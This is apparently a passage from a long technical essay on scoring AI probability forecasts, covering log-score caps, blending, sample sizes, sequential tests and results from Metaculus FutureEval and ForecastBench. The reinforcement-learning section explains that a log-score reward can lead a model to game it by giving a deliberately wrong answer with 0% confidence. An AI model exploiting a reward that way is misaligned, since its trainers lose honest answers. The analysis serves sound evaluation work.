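A cap hides differences between small probabilities that someone forecasting rare but dangerous AI behavior may need to see. With a cap of 0.1%, a model that gives a probability of one in a thousand always gets the same score as a model that gives one in a million. For a disaster that would cost a billion dollars, the first probability implies an expected loss of a million dollars and the second a thousand. Without a cap, scores on 10,000 independent statements could distinguish the two models. If the real chance were one in a thousand, the first model would finish about 85 bits ahead on average.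 If it were one in a million, probably none of the events would happen, and the second model would finish 14 bits ahead.

Any particular cap is also hard to justify. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) studies forecasters on Good Judgment Open, where probabilities of exactly 0% and 100% are not uncommon. The study uses the Brier score, partly because the log score would need an adjustment for these forecasts and no adjustment seemed clearly better than the others.

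The choice of cap can change the score considerably. Suppose a model gives 0% to each of 100 statements, one of which is true. With a cap of 1%, it scores the same as a 1% base rate. With a cap of 0.1%, its total score is 2.0 bits below the base rate's, and with a cap of one in a million it is 11.9 bits below. An evaluator should therefore choose the cap before seeing the outcomes and report how many forecasts it changed. A sensible cap is no higher than the lowest cost-loss ratio among the forecasts' users.

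### Mixing with the baseline

Another way to avoid infinite losses is to blend each probability with the baseline. If the model states q and the baseline is b, the blended probability is

(1 − w)q + wb,

where w is a small weight, such as 1%. With a base rate of 20%, a forecast of 0% becomes 0.2%. Blending acts like insurance. With a weight of 1%, the model can never fall more than log₂(100) = 6.64 bits behind the baseline on any statement, and blending can never cost it more than 0.0145 bits. A gambler facing fair odds gets the same protection by holding back 1% of the money from every bet.

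Roulston and Smith blended the Heathrow forecasts in this way by adding a fictitious simulation to the 51 real ones. If all 51 agreed, the other outcome still got a probability of 0.5/52, or 0.96%. They call this method crude and mention that better ones could use past weather. Metaculus similarly adds a flat distribution of height 0.01 to every forecast on questions about dates and quantities.

Blending keeps more information than a fixed cap when events are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a 1% blend turns a forecast of 0 into 0.001%, one hundredth of Metaculus' cap. Blending also preserves the order of forecasts, so a forecast of one in a million still scores differently from a forecast of one in a thousand.

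But if the evaluator does the blending, a model can gain by exaggerating. With a base rate of 20% that gets a weight of 1%, a model whose estimate is 5% should state 4.85%, so that the blend is 5%. The model's developer should therefore blend the forecasts before submitting them. The evaluator can then use the ordinary log score, which gives the developer a reason to choose a good weight.

### Asymmetric scores

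The log score gives the same penalty for assigning 1% to a true statement as for assigning 99% to a false one. For earthquakes, a missed disaster may matter far more than a false alarm. MacKay suggests a proper score that treats the two errors differently. A forecaster who gives an earthquake probability q scores 1 − q if there is no earthquake and 1 − q + ln q if there is one. If the real chance is p, the expected score is 1 − q + p ln q. Its derivative with respect to q is p/q − 1, which is zero only at q = p, so the forecaster maximizes the expected score by reporting the real chance.

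Suppose the right forecast for an earthquake is usually about one in a million. A forecaster who gives it receives almost the full payment of 1 nearly every time. Raising the forecast to one in ten gives up a tenth of that payment, but if an earthquake strikes, the extra penalty is 2.3 instead of 13.8.

This score limits the penalty for a false alarm but not for a miss. A forecaster who states 100% when no earthquake happens scores 0, while one who states 0% before an earthquake still loses an infinite amount, so MacKay would probably forbid forecasts of 0%. For rare events, the score is almost identical to the log score in natural units. If nothing happens, a 1% forecast loses 0.01005 under the log score and 0.01 under this one.

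Raghu and colleagues include an asymmetric score that is bounded on both sides. It weights each cost-loss ratio a in proportion to a(1 − a)³, so the weight peaks at 25%, where it is nine times the weight at 75%. This could suit an agent that should ask for help when its chance of success falls below about 25%. It would be a poor choice for rare events, because a ratio of 1% gets less than a tenth of the weight at 25%.

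Both scores lack the properties that make bits useful. Neither measures message length or the growth of a gambler's money, and rewording a claim as its opposite can change the result.

### Rounding to whole percentages

A model that answers only in whole percentages loses almost no bits in the middle of the range. Stating 50% when the real chance is 50.5% lowers its expected score by less than 0.0001 bits. Near 0 and 1, rounding can lower the score by more than the model could have gained over the base rate.

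If the real chance is 0.1%, a model limited to whole percentages must choose between 0% and 1%. Stating 0% risks an infinite loss, while stating 1% adds 0.0097 bits per statement to the average loss, nearly doubling it from its lowest possible value of 0.0114 bits. On a set of statements with a base rate of 0.1%, a model that knew the base rate and rounded it up to 1% would therefore score well below the baseline.

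Rounding also reduces discrimination, because 0.6% and 1.4% both become 1%, and remapping can't undo that. For rare events, an evaluator should ask for more decimal places or for odds such as "1 in 2,000". If a model still answers "0%", the evaluator could read it as "less than 0.5%" and score it as 0.25%, provided they stated this rule in the instructions beforehand.

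## How many statements a reliable score needs

Model A gained an average of 0.153 bits on its 100 statements, but its average would have been different on another 100 of the same kind. We can roughly estimate how different from the spread of the individual gains, which range from −1 to +1.585 bits. Their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, is 0.68 bits. Dividing it by the square root of the number of statements gives the *standard error* of the average, 0.68/√100 = 0.068 bits.

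*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If the questions are independent and there are enough of them, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the sample's average contains the pool's average in about 95% of tests. For Model A, this *95% interval* runs from 0.02 to 0.29 bits, so Model A probably beats the base rate, but its real gain could be tiny or almost twice the measured one.

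An evaluator can also estimate in advance how many statements a test needs. A common target is an 80% chance that the 95% interval will lie entirely above zero. If the real average gain is g and the standard deviation is s, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g².

This gives about 155 statements for Model A. With only 100, the chance of detecting its gain is about 61%.

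Smaller gains need more statements. But if a calibrated model's gain is small because its probabilities stay close to the baseline's, the standard deviation s is small too. Then s² is roughly 2.9g, and the formula simplifies to about 23/g. A gain of 0.05 bits needs about 450 statements, and a gain of 0.01 needs about 2,300. This shortcut gives too low a number when most of the gain comes from a few rare events. For Finley's tornado forecasts it gives about 700, while the full formula gives about 1,260.

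Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (*Foresight Arena*, 2026) did a similar calculation for AI agents that try to beat the prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 in the Brier score takes about 350 predictions. Near even odds, that improvement is worth about 0.058 bits, and the shortcut gives 390 predictions. They estimate that detecting an improvement of 0.01 would take four times as many predictions as detecting 0.02. That is right if the individual scores vary as much as before. But if the agent's edge is smaller because it stays closer to the market price, its scores also vary less, and twice as many predictions should be enough.

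### Comparing two models on the same statements

Model A gained 0.187 bits more per statement than Model B. A reader who knows only the two average gains and their standard errors, 0.068 for Model A and 0.150 for Model B, would calculate the standard error of the difference as √(0.068² + 0.150²) = 0.165 bits. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from −0.14 to 0.51 bits, so Model B could be the better model.

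In a *paired comparison*, the evaluator subtracts Model B's gain from Model A's on each statement and calculates the standard error from the 100 differences. This standard error is only 0.088 bits, so the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.36 and excludes zero. The two models tend to gain and lose on the same statements, so subtraction removes this shared variation. Without pairing, the same precision would require 3.5 times as many statements. Miller therefore recommends publishing paired differences and their standard errors whenever two models answer the same questions.

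Contests are often too short to tell good forecasters apart. MacKay calculates that someone whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won the department's first football forecasting tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 on the Brier score, but a convincing win would have needed a margin of about 0.02.

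The *bootstrap* estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. It draws 100 statements at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and averages their gains. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. For Model A, the interval is 0.02 to 0.29, almost the same as before. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses the bootstrap for paired differences between models on Polymarket questions. Miller considers it unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for figures whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as the split between discrimination and miscalibration.

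### When the largest losses have not happened yet

Both methods can mislead when few statements are true, because they use only the losses that have already occurred. Suppose again that a model gives 0.1% to each of 100 statements whose real chance is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them comes true. The model then gains 0.013 bits on every statement, so the standard deviation is zero and the 95% interval has no width. The bootstrap interval has no width either, since every statement it can draw has the same gain. Both methods therefore report a certain gain of 0.013 bits per statement, when the model's long-run average is a loss of 0.020 bits.

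Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the same collapse in accuracy tests when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also did poorly. They advise against using the standard formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. One alternative they recommend is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely.

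In the example, none of the 100 statements was true, which gives a Bayesian 95% interval of 0.025% to 3.6% for the rate of true statements. The model gave every statement the same probability, so we can convert each end into an average gain, which produces an interval from −0.11 to +0.012 bits. This interval correctly shows that the model may be doing much worse than the base rate.

If a model states many different probabilities, a simpler check is to recalculate the average as if one more of its unlikely statements had come true. Here, that would have turned the average gain of 0.013 bits into a loss of 0.020 bits. A sample of about 300 statements gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event with a 1% probability, but establishing that this model is worse than the base rate takes about 2,100 statements for an 80% chance of success.

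Paired differences have similar problems. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) reports that the estimated variance of log-score differences can be too low when there are few data points and the models predict about equally well. The estimate can also be too high if the data include an outlier.

### Statements that share a cause

The standard error of 0.068 assumes that the gains are independent. If ten statements depend on the same election, a model that is wrong about the winner may lose bits on all ten. The usual correction divides the number of statements by the *design effect*,

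1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of statements in each group and ρ is the correlation between gains in the same group. With ten groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so 100 statements carry as much information as about 27 independent ones.

| 100 statements in groups of | Equivalent independent statements | Model A's standard error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.068 |
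| 2 | 77 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.131 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.176 |

With groups of ten, Model A's interval widens to between −0.10 and 0.41 bits, so its gain might be due to chance. Adding more statements to the same ten groups would help little. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of statements in ten groups is equivalent to only about 33 independent ones (10/0.3). Matching 155 independent statements takes at least 47 groups.

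Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varies when math problems are generated from shared templates. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the right score only 51% of the time.

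The evaluator can allow for groups by calculating a *clustered standard error*. They subtract the overall average from each gain, add up the results within each group, square each group's total and add the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by the number of statements, is the clustered standard error. Miller found that it was three times the ordinary standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Repeated answers to one statement also form a group, so asking a model about the same 100 statements ten times doesn't produce 1,000 independent results.

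The bootstrap can also resample whole groups. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) does this with nine families of related questions, keeping translations and repeats together. But nine is a small number of groups. In Qiu's tests, intervals made by resampling ten templates contained the right score 85% of the time, and those made by resampling two software repositories contained it only 53% of the time. For the math problems, Qiu estimated the correlation from other questions and widened the usual interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Those intervals contained the right score between 93% and 98% of the time.

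No correction works if all the outcomes depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden fair coin that determines whether every later toss has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. A forecaster who always says two-thirds gains 0.082 bits per toss over a 50% baseline if the chance is two-thirds, and loses 0.252 if it is one-third. Across the two cases, the strategy loses an average of 0.085 bits per toss. But after 1,000 tosses in the favorable case, the ordinary standard error is 0.015, so the gain looks certain.

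### Testing as the outcomes arrive

Stopping an evaluation as soon as the interval excludes zero raises the rate of false alarms, and evaluators may be tempted to do this because outcomes often arrive over months. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate on 600 forecasts. Checking the results after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts as well as at the end raised the rate to 12%, and to as much as 15% in some simulations.

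The log score allows a test in which the evaluator can check the results any number of times. The evaluator fixes the baseline in advance and keeps a running total of the bits gained. If the baseline's probability for each statement is right given the earlier outcomes, the chance that the total ever reaches log₂(20) ≈ 4.32 bits is at most 5%.

The reason is that the model is making a fair bet. A running total of 4.32 bits means that the gambler who bets on the model's probabilities has multiplied their money by 20. If the baseline's probability b is right and the model states q, the expected multiplier on each bet is

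b × (q/b) + (1 − b) × (1 − q)/(1 − b) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

No choice of q makes this bet profitable on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20 therefore ends with at most $1 on average, so they reach $20 at most one time in twenty. This is Ville's inequality, which *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) uses to build several tests of forecasters.

Model A would reach 4.32 bits after about 30 statements on average, far fewer than the 155 calculated earlier. It takes fewer because reaching that total only shows that the base rate is wrong for at least some statements. If the base rate were right for all of them, Model A would lose an average of 0.148 bits per statement, so a steady gain would soon become implausible. Showing that a model's average gain is above zero takes more evidence. Henzi and Ziegel found that sequential tests of whether one forecast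 scores better than another are usually less likely to detect a difference than a standard test with a fixed sample size.

Reaching 4.32 bits may therefore show only that the baseline was wrong. If the real rate is 20% and the baseline is 5%, a forecaster who always says 20% will typically pass the threshold within a few dozen statements on free bits alone. Even when the baseline is the correct overall rate, Model B would more likely than not reach 4.32 bits at some point in its first 100 statements, although it loses 0.035 bits per statement on average, because its individual gains and losses are large enough to make the running total swing widely. Choe and Ramdas point out that rejecting such a strict hypothesis shows only that the model was better at some point, which may be unsurprising.

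The test can also fail when statements share a cause. Suppose ten statements all come true if one candidate wins an election and all prove false otherwise, and the baseline gives each of them 50%. A model that gives all ten 90% has an even chance of gaining 8.5 bits. The baseline is right for each statement on its own, but once the first outcome is known, 50% is wrong for the other nine. The evaluator should therefore count the ten as a single bet.

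Choe and Ramdas propose a *confidence sequence* for testing the average gain while outcomes are still arriving. This is a series of intervals with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the real average up to that time. They used the Brier score to compare ten years of FiveThirtyEight's baseball forecasts with bookmakers' odds. From about the 10,000th game, the intervals showed that the bookmakers had done better on average. The main version of the method requires a bounded score, so an evaluator who uses log loss should first cap the probabilities or blend them with the baseline.

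### Choosing the best of many

The winner's score in a comparison usually overstates its skill, because it won partly by luck. Suppose 20 models have a real gain of zero, and their gains vary as much from statement to statement as Model A's. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show an average gain of about 0.127 bits on 100 statements, which is close to Model A's 0.153. Models that answer the same statements tend to be lucky together, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their average gains is 0.5, the best would show about 0.09 bits. The same overstatement occurs when a developer tries 20 prompts on one model and reports the best result.

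One remedy is a stricter threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, tests every pair of models and corrects for the number of tests, including any that a user might not have reported. One of its methods, Holm's, begins by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of tests. If 20 models were compared with the base rate, the best would need a gain of about 0.21 bits on 100 statements, and Model A would fail. In the sequential test, the best of 20 running totals would need to reach log₂(400) = 8.64 bits instead of 4.32. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) develops methods for monitoring many forecasters at once.

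Evaluators should also account for choices that they made without looking at the scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding test items doesn't reduce the variation due to the choice of prompt, AI judge or temperature. It cites a study in which deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. An evaluator can measure this variation by repeating the test with several reasonable prompts and publishing all the results.

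The surest remedy is to score the winner again on new statements that weren't used to choose it. These should also depend on different events, because if both sets were about the aftermath of one election, the same lucky guess would raise both scores. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

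## Collecting probabilities from AI models, and how well they score

Evaluators commonly get a probability from a language model by asking for a number, by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words "Yes" and "No", or by asking the same yes-or-no question many times and taking the share of "Yes" answers. These methods can give very different probabilities for the same statement, so a score describes both the model and the method used to question it.

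Asking for a number works with any model. The model writes "Probability: 70%" and the evaluator scores the 70%.

Reading the answer tokens requires access to the model's internal probabilities. If the model gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 15%, with the rest spread over other words, the estimate is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 80%. This measures how likely the model is to write "Yes" next, which depends on what it has already written. After writing three paragraphs on why a bill will pass, a model may put 99% on "Yes" even though it would have stated 70% if asked for a number.

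Counting measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. A model that would state 70% might answer "Yes" 20 times out of 20. Counting then produces a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite if the bill fails.

Asking a model for a probability several times and averaging the answers is safer than asking once. Suppose a model states 60% once and 90% once. The average, 75%, has a loss of 0.415 bits if the statement is true and 2 bits if it is false. The losses of the two separate answers average 0.444 bits if it is true and 2.322 bits if it is false. Because the log loss curve bends upwards, the loss of an average forecast is never higher than the average of the separate losses.

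*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. All resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The bare models were prompted directly with each question. The table gives their Brier scores. Lower is better, and always stating 50% scores 0.25.

| Model | One stated probability | Average of ten | Answer tokens |
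|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 | 0.265 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

The probabilities taken from answer tokens scored worst because the models wrote out their reasoning first, which pushed the probability of the next word towards 0 or 1. These probabilities separated true statements from false ones about as well as the stated numbers did, so their low score came mostly from poor calibration, and remapping could correct much of that. Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies that disagree about whether token probabilities are well calibrated.

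Dai and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in their forecasts. The answers were a poor guide to which forecasts would turn out badly, and the spread between repeated forecasts was a better guide.

### Prompts, reasoning and search

Metaculus runs dozens of in-house bots that differ mainly in the language model they use. Each bot searches the news, answers a shared prompt five times, and submits a combined forecast. The prompt is about 30 lines long and requires the model to give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which probably lowers the probability of most dramatic events.

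Rewriting the prompt has had little reliable effect. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven analyses, describes a prompt for GPT-4.1 that software had optimized to match human forecasts on the site. It beat the original prompt by that measure. In a live tournament of about 350 questions it did worse, averaging 2.76 Peer points per question compared with 4.71. (Peer points measure a forecaster's lead over the others on the same questions, and about 69 of them make one bit.)

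The amount of reasoning mattered more. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 with the standard setting, a difference of about 0.1 bits. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the version with more reasoning won in all eight pairs tested. Because all eight pairs answered the same questions, this is weaker evidence than eight independent wins.

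Search can matter even more. The synthesis cites a live test in which removing search from one system, AIA Forecaster, made its Brier score 3.6 times as high. No search provider was consistently better than the others, but bots that used several sources tended to score better.

### When the answer leaks

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often test models on questions that have already resolved. The answers may then be in the model's training data, or the model may find them through search. Either can produce a large gain without any forecasting skill. Suppose 20 of 100 statements are true, and a model has access to the outcomes of ten of them, two true and eight false. If it assigns 99% to those two, 1% to those eight, and the 20% base rate to the other 90, it gains 0.071 bits per statement, almost half of Model A's gain.

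Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Metaculus cites a study, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know an outcome. Restricting searches to old pages is also unreliable, because search engines sometimes record the wrong date for an article.

In one widely discussed backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, a language model had a Brier score of 0.0934 and the human crowd had 0.0952. The result did not replicate on a different set of questions. The model's lead also depended on recalibrating its forecasts but not the crowd's. Its original score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's.

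A model's score therefore depends partly on when its training data ends. On a leaderboard run by FutureSearch, these dates range from June 2025 to May 2026, while the questions are set in late April and May 2026. The newest models may have seen news from after the date they are supposed to be forecasting from. Models with old training data have the opposite problem, because they lack recent information. On a benchmark cited in the Metaculus synthesis, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' knowledge aged.

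### Training on a proper score

A proper score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The model reasons about a question and states a probability. Once the outcome is known, the training program gives it the log score or the negative Brier score as a reward. Because both scores are proper, honest probabilities receive the highest average reward.

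The choice of score matters when the model also chooses the answer that it is rating. Two papers from 2025 deal with this case. *Rewarding Doubt* uses the log score to train a model's confidence in its answers, and *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues, combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier penalty. With one point for a correct answer, the combined reward is

c − (q − c)²,

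where q is the stated probability of being right and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best q is p, and the expected reward is then p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating an honest probability for it.

If the log score in natural units replaces the Brier penalty, a model can sometimes earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0% earns exactly 0. That is more than the average for any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Yes-or-no forecasts don't have this problem, because the model can't choose which statement it has to rate.

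Dai and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained to forecast. OpenForecaster-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, along with questions from Metaculus, with accuracy and the Brier score as rewards. Future-as-a-label-32B is a version of Qwen3-32B trained on 5,120 generated questions with the log score as the reward. The table compares each with its original Qwen3 model, both before and after isotonic regression, the remapping that merges neighboring groups. The last column is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing would give 50%.

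| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error (points) | True ranked above false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 16.4 | 63.3% |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 8.4 | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, remapped | 0.141 | 5.4 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 11.1 | 66.1% |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 | 4.6 | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, remapped | 0.137 | 4.0 | 66.2% |

Training mostly improved calibration, and a remapping fitted in seconds did as well as training or better on the Brier score. Only training made the models noticeably better at telling true statements from false ones, but by at most three percentage points.

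Neither method reliably improved scores on questions from a different platform, Kalshi. The original Qwen3-32B had a Brier score of 0.238, which was better than the remapped version's 0.244 and Future-as-a-label-32B's 0.258. OpenForecaster-8B scored 0.244, an improvement on its original model's 0.258.

### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Dai and colleagues' own method uses a small language model to correct the forecasts of a larger one. The small model takes the question and the larger model's probability as input, then produces a mix of five Beta distributions, which together form one curve over all the probabilities from 0 to 100%. The curve's average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is.

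The calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the curve should be. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and the chance it gives to "yes" is α/(α + β). The curves with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2) both give 60%, so they have the same log loss whatever happens, although the second is much wider. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second training target, the spread of human forecasts on the same question. On Metaculus this is the range of individual forecasts. Polymarket publishes only a price, so they used the price's movements over time, which are a rougher measure of disagreement.

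They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and used another 1,917 to choose settings. On the 1,614 test questions, it lowered the Brier score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.146 to 0.125 and the expected calibration error from 10.4 percentage points to 2.7. Isotonic regression, which remaps the probabilities without a language model, reached a Brier score of 0.129, so about four fifths of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which needs only a remapping.

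Unlike a remapping, the calibrator takes the question as input, so it can adjust two forecasts of 70% differently. With it, the chance of ranking a true statement above a false one rose from 72.3% to 74.2%. It also performed better on Kalshi, where it lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.228.

The human crowd's Brier score on the test questions was 0.061, half that of the best corrected model. The models all date from 2024 and 2025 and worked without news, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate or well calibrated current systems with search are. Metaculus found similar miscalibration in bots that did have search, since recalibrating their forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

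### Bots against professionals

The best live evidence comes from Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments. The spring 2026 tournament ran from January 7 to April 15 and had 173 bots. Metaculus canceled 30 questions and scored the other 297, of which 56% were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15, 31% asked for a number, and 13% were multiple choice. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and stayed open for an hour and a half.

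Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, which Metaculus picked at random. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

Metaculus then compared a team of bots with a team of professionals. To choose the bot team, it ranked the bots on the questions that the professionals had not answered and took the top ten, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score is 100 × ln(B/P), where B and P are the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to the actual outcome. Dividing the score by 69.3 (100 × ln 2) converts it to bits.

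| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval | In bits | 95% interval in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −0.16 | −0.31 to −0.01 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −0.13 | −0.27 to 0.01 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −0.26 | −0.41 to −0.10 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | −0.289 | −0.41 to −0.16 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −0.018 | −0.07 to 0.03 |
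| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | −0.004 | about −0.10 to 0.09 |

The summer interval, reconstructed from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports, is wider than the spring one. So although the summer gap was the smallest yet, the spring result is stronger evidence that the real gap is small.

The conversion to bits is only approximate from 2025 onwards, when the tournaments began to include numerical questions, because Metaculus apparently halves the scores on those questions. It lists a maximum Peer score of 408 for them, which is half of what the formula would give for the sharpest and flattest forecasts the site allows. Scores on yes-or-no questions convert exactly. On those questions, the bot team's score rose from −14.8 (−0.21 bits) in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 (−0.04 bits) in spring 2026. As a geometric average, the bots gave the actual outcome about 14% less probability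 than the professionals did in the earlier tournament and about 2.5% less in the later one.

The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because the overall difference between the two results is about four standard errors. The earlier tournament had 96 bots and 348 questions, 93 of them shared with the professionals. However, the two tournaments did not use the same questions. The bots had done especially badly on multiple-choice questions in 2025, scoring −32.9 on 17 of them, and the shared set in spring 2026 had only nine.

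Nobody can yet tell whether the professionals are still slightly ahead. If their real lead were 1.25 points and scores varied as much as they did in spring, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 1,650 shared questions, or more than 16 tournaments the size of the spring one. The professionals scored better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to lead by larger margins on the questions where they scored better.

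These results are for whole forecasting systems rather than models alone. The winner in spring, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of news search in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. The best of Metaculus' simple in-house bots came 18th. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the team's score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. When people and bots were ranked together, individual professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

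### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with search. Tests for a difference from the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for this system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

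A high p-value doesn't establish that two forecasters are equally good. This comparison is also weaker because the superforecasters last made forecasts in July 2024, so they and the newer systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

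The market questions raise a different objection. Entrants see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due, and could simply copy it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that nobody has established whether the top systems do more than that, and points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. (Good Judgment sells the services of human superforecasters.)

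The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always stating 50% gets 50. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that on August 11, 2026, submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the market questions. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The institute's own models, which have no news or search, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying the price.

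Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the price by about 0.02 on the Brier score, and both improvements are significant without the correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair for those two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

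The benchmark rescales all scores as new questions resolve, so index scores can change even when the forecasts don't. This rescaling lowered the superforecasters' score by 4.7 points between April and August 2026.

Converting any of these figures to bits requires the individual forecasts. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. In that range, forecasts with very different log scores get nearly the same Brier score, so ForecastBench provides little evidence of how well these systems handle small probabilities.

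### Gains over a base rate

FutureEval and ForecastBench measure AI systems against professionals, other bots or market prices. Neither reports a gain over the base rate as its main result.

The closest figure in the Metaculus synthesis comes from Mantic, a company that used reinforcement learning to train the open model gpt-oss-120b. Training raised the model's Baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 in a backtest on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. If these were yes-or-no questions like those in that quarter's bot tournament, where 20% resolved "yes", always answering 20% would have earned about 28 points. The model's gain over the base rate would then be about 0.11 bits before training and 0.18 after, slightly more than Model A's.

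Dai and colleagues' main table of results has no base-rate forecast either, and adding one might change how readers interpret the results. After a simple recalibration, all four models in the table were right on 82% or 83% of the questions. Always saying "no" would be right about as often if 17% of the questions resolved "yes". In that case, a constant forecast of 17% would have a Brier score of 0.141, better than the uncorrected forecasts of all four models. Like Model B's, those forecasts would have contained information about the outcomes and still scored worse than the base rate.

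Metaculus could easily fill this gap by entering a bot that always forecasts the site's long-run share of "yes" answers, about 30%. Its average loss would have been about 0.76 bits per yes-or-no question in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.92 bits in spring 2026. Subtracting another bot's average loss from the figure for the same period would give that bot's gain over the base rate.

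## Scoring forecasts of dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments want to know in advance whether a new AI model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. Forecasters can predict that the model will pass a certain test, that it will give real help to someone attempting harm, or that harm will follow. These outcomes arrive at very different times, and different people judge them.

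| Statement | Example | When the outcome arrives | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will pass a test | An AI will match top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | Days or weeks after release | The developer or an outside tester |
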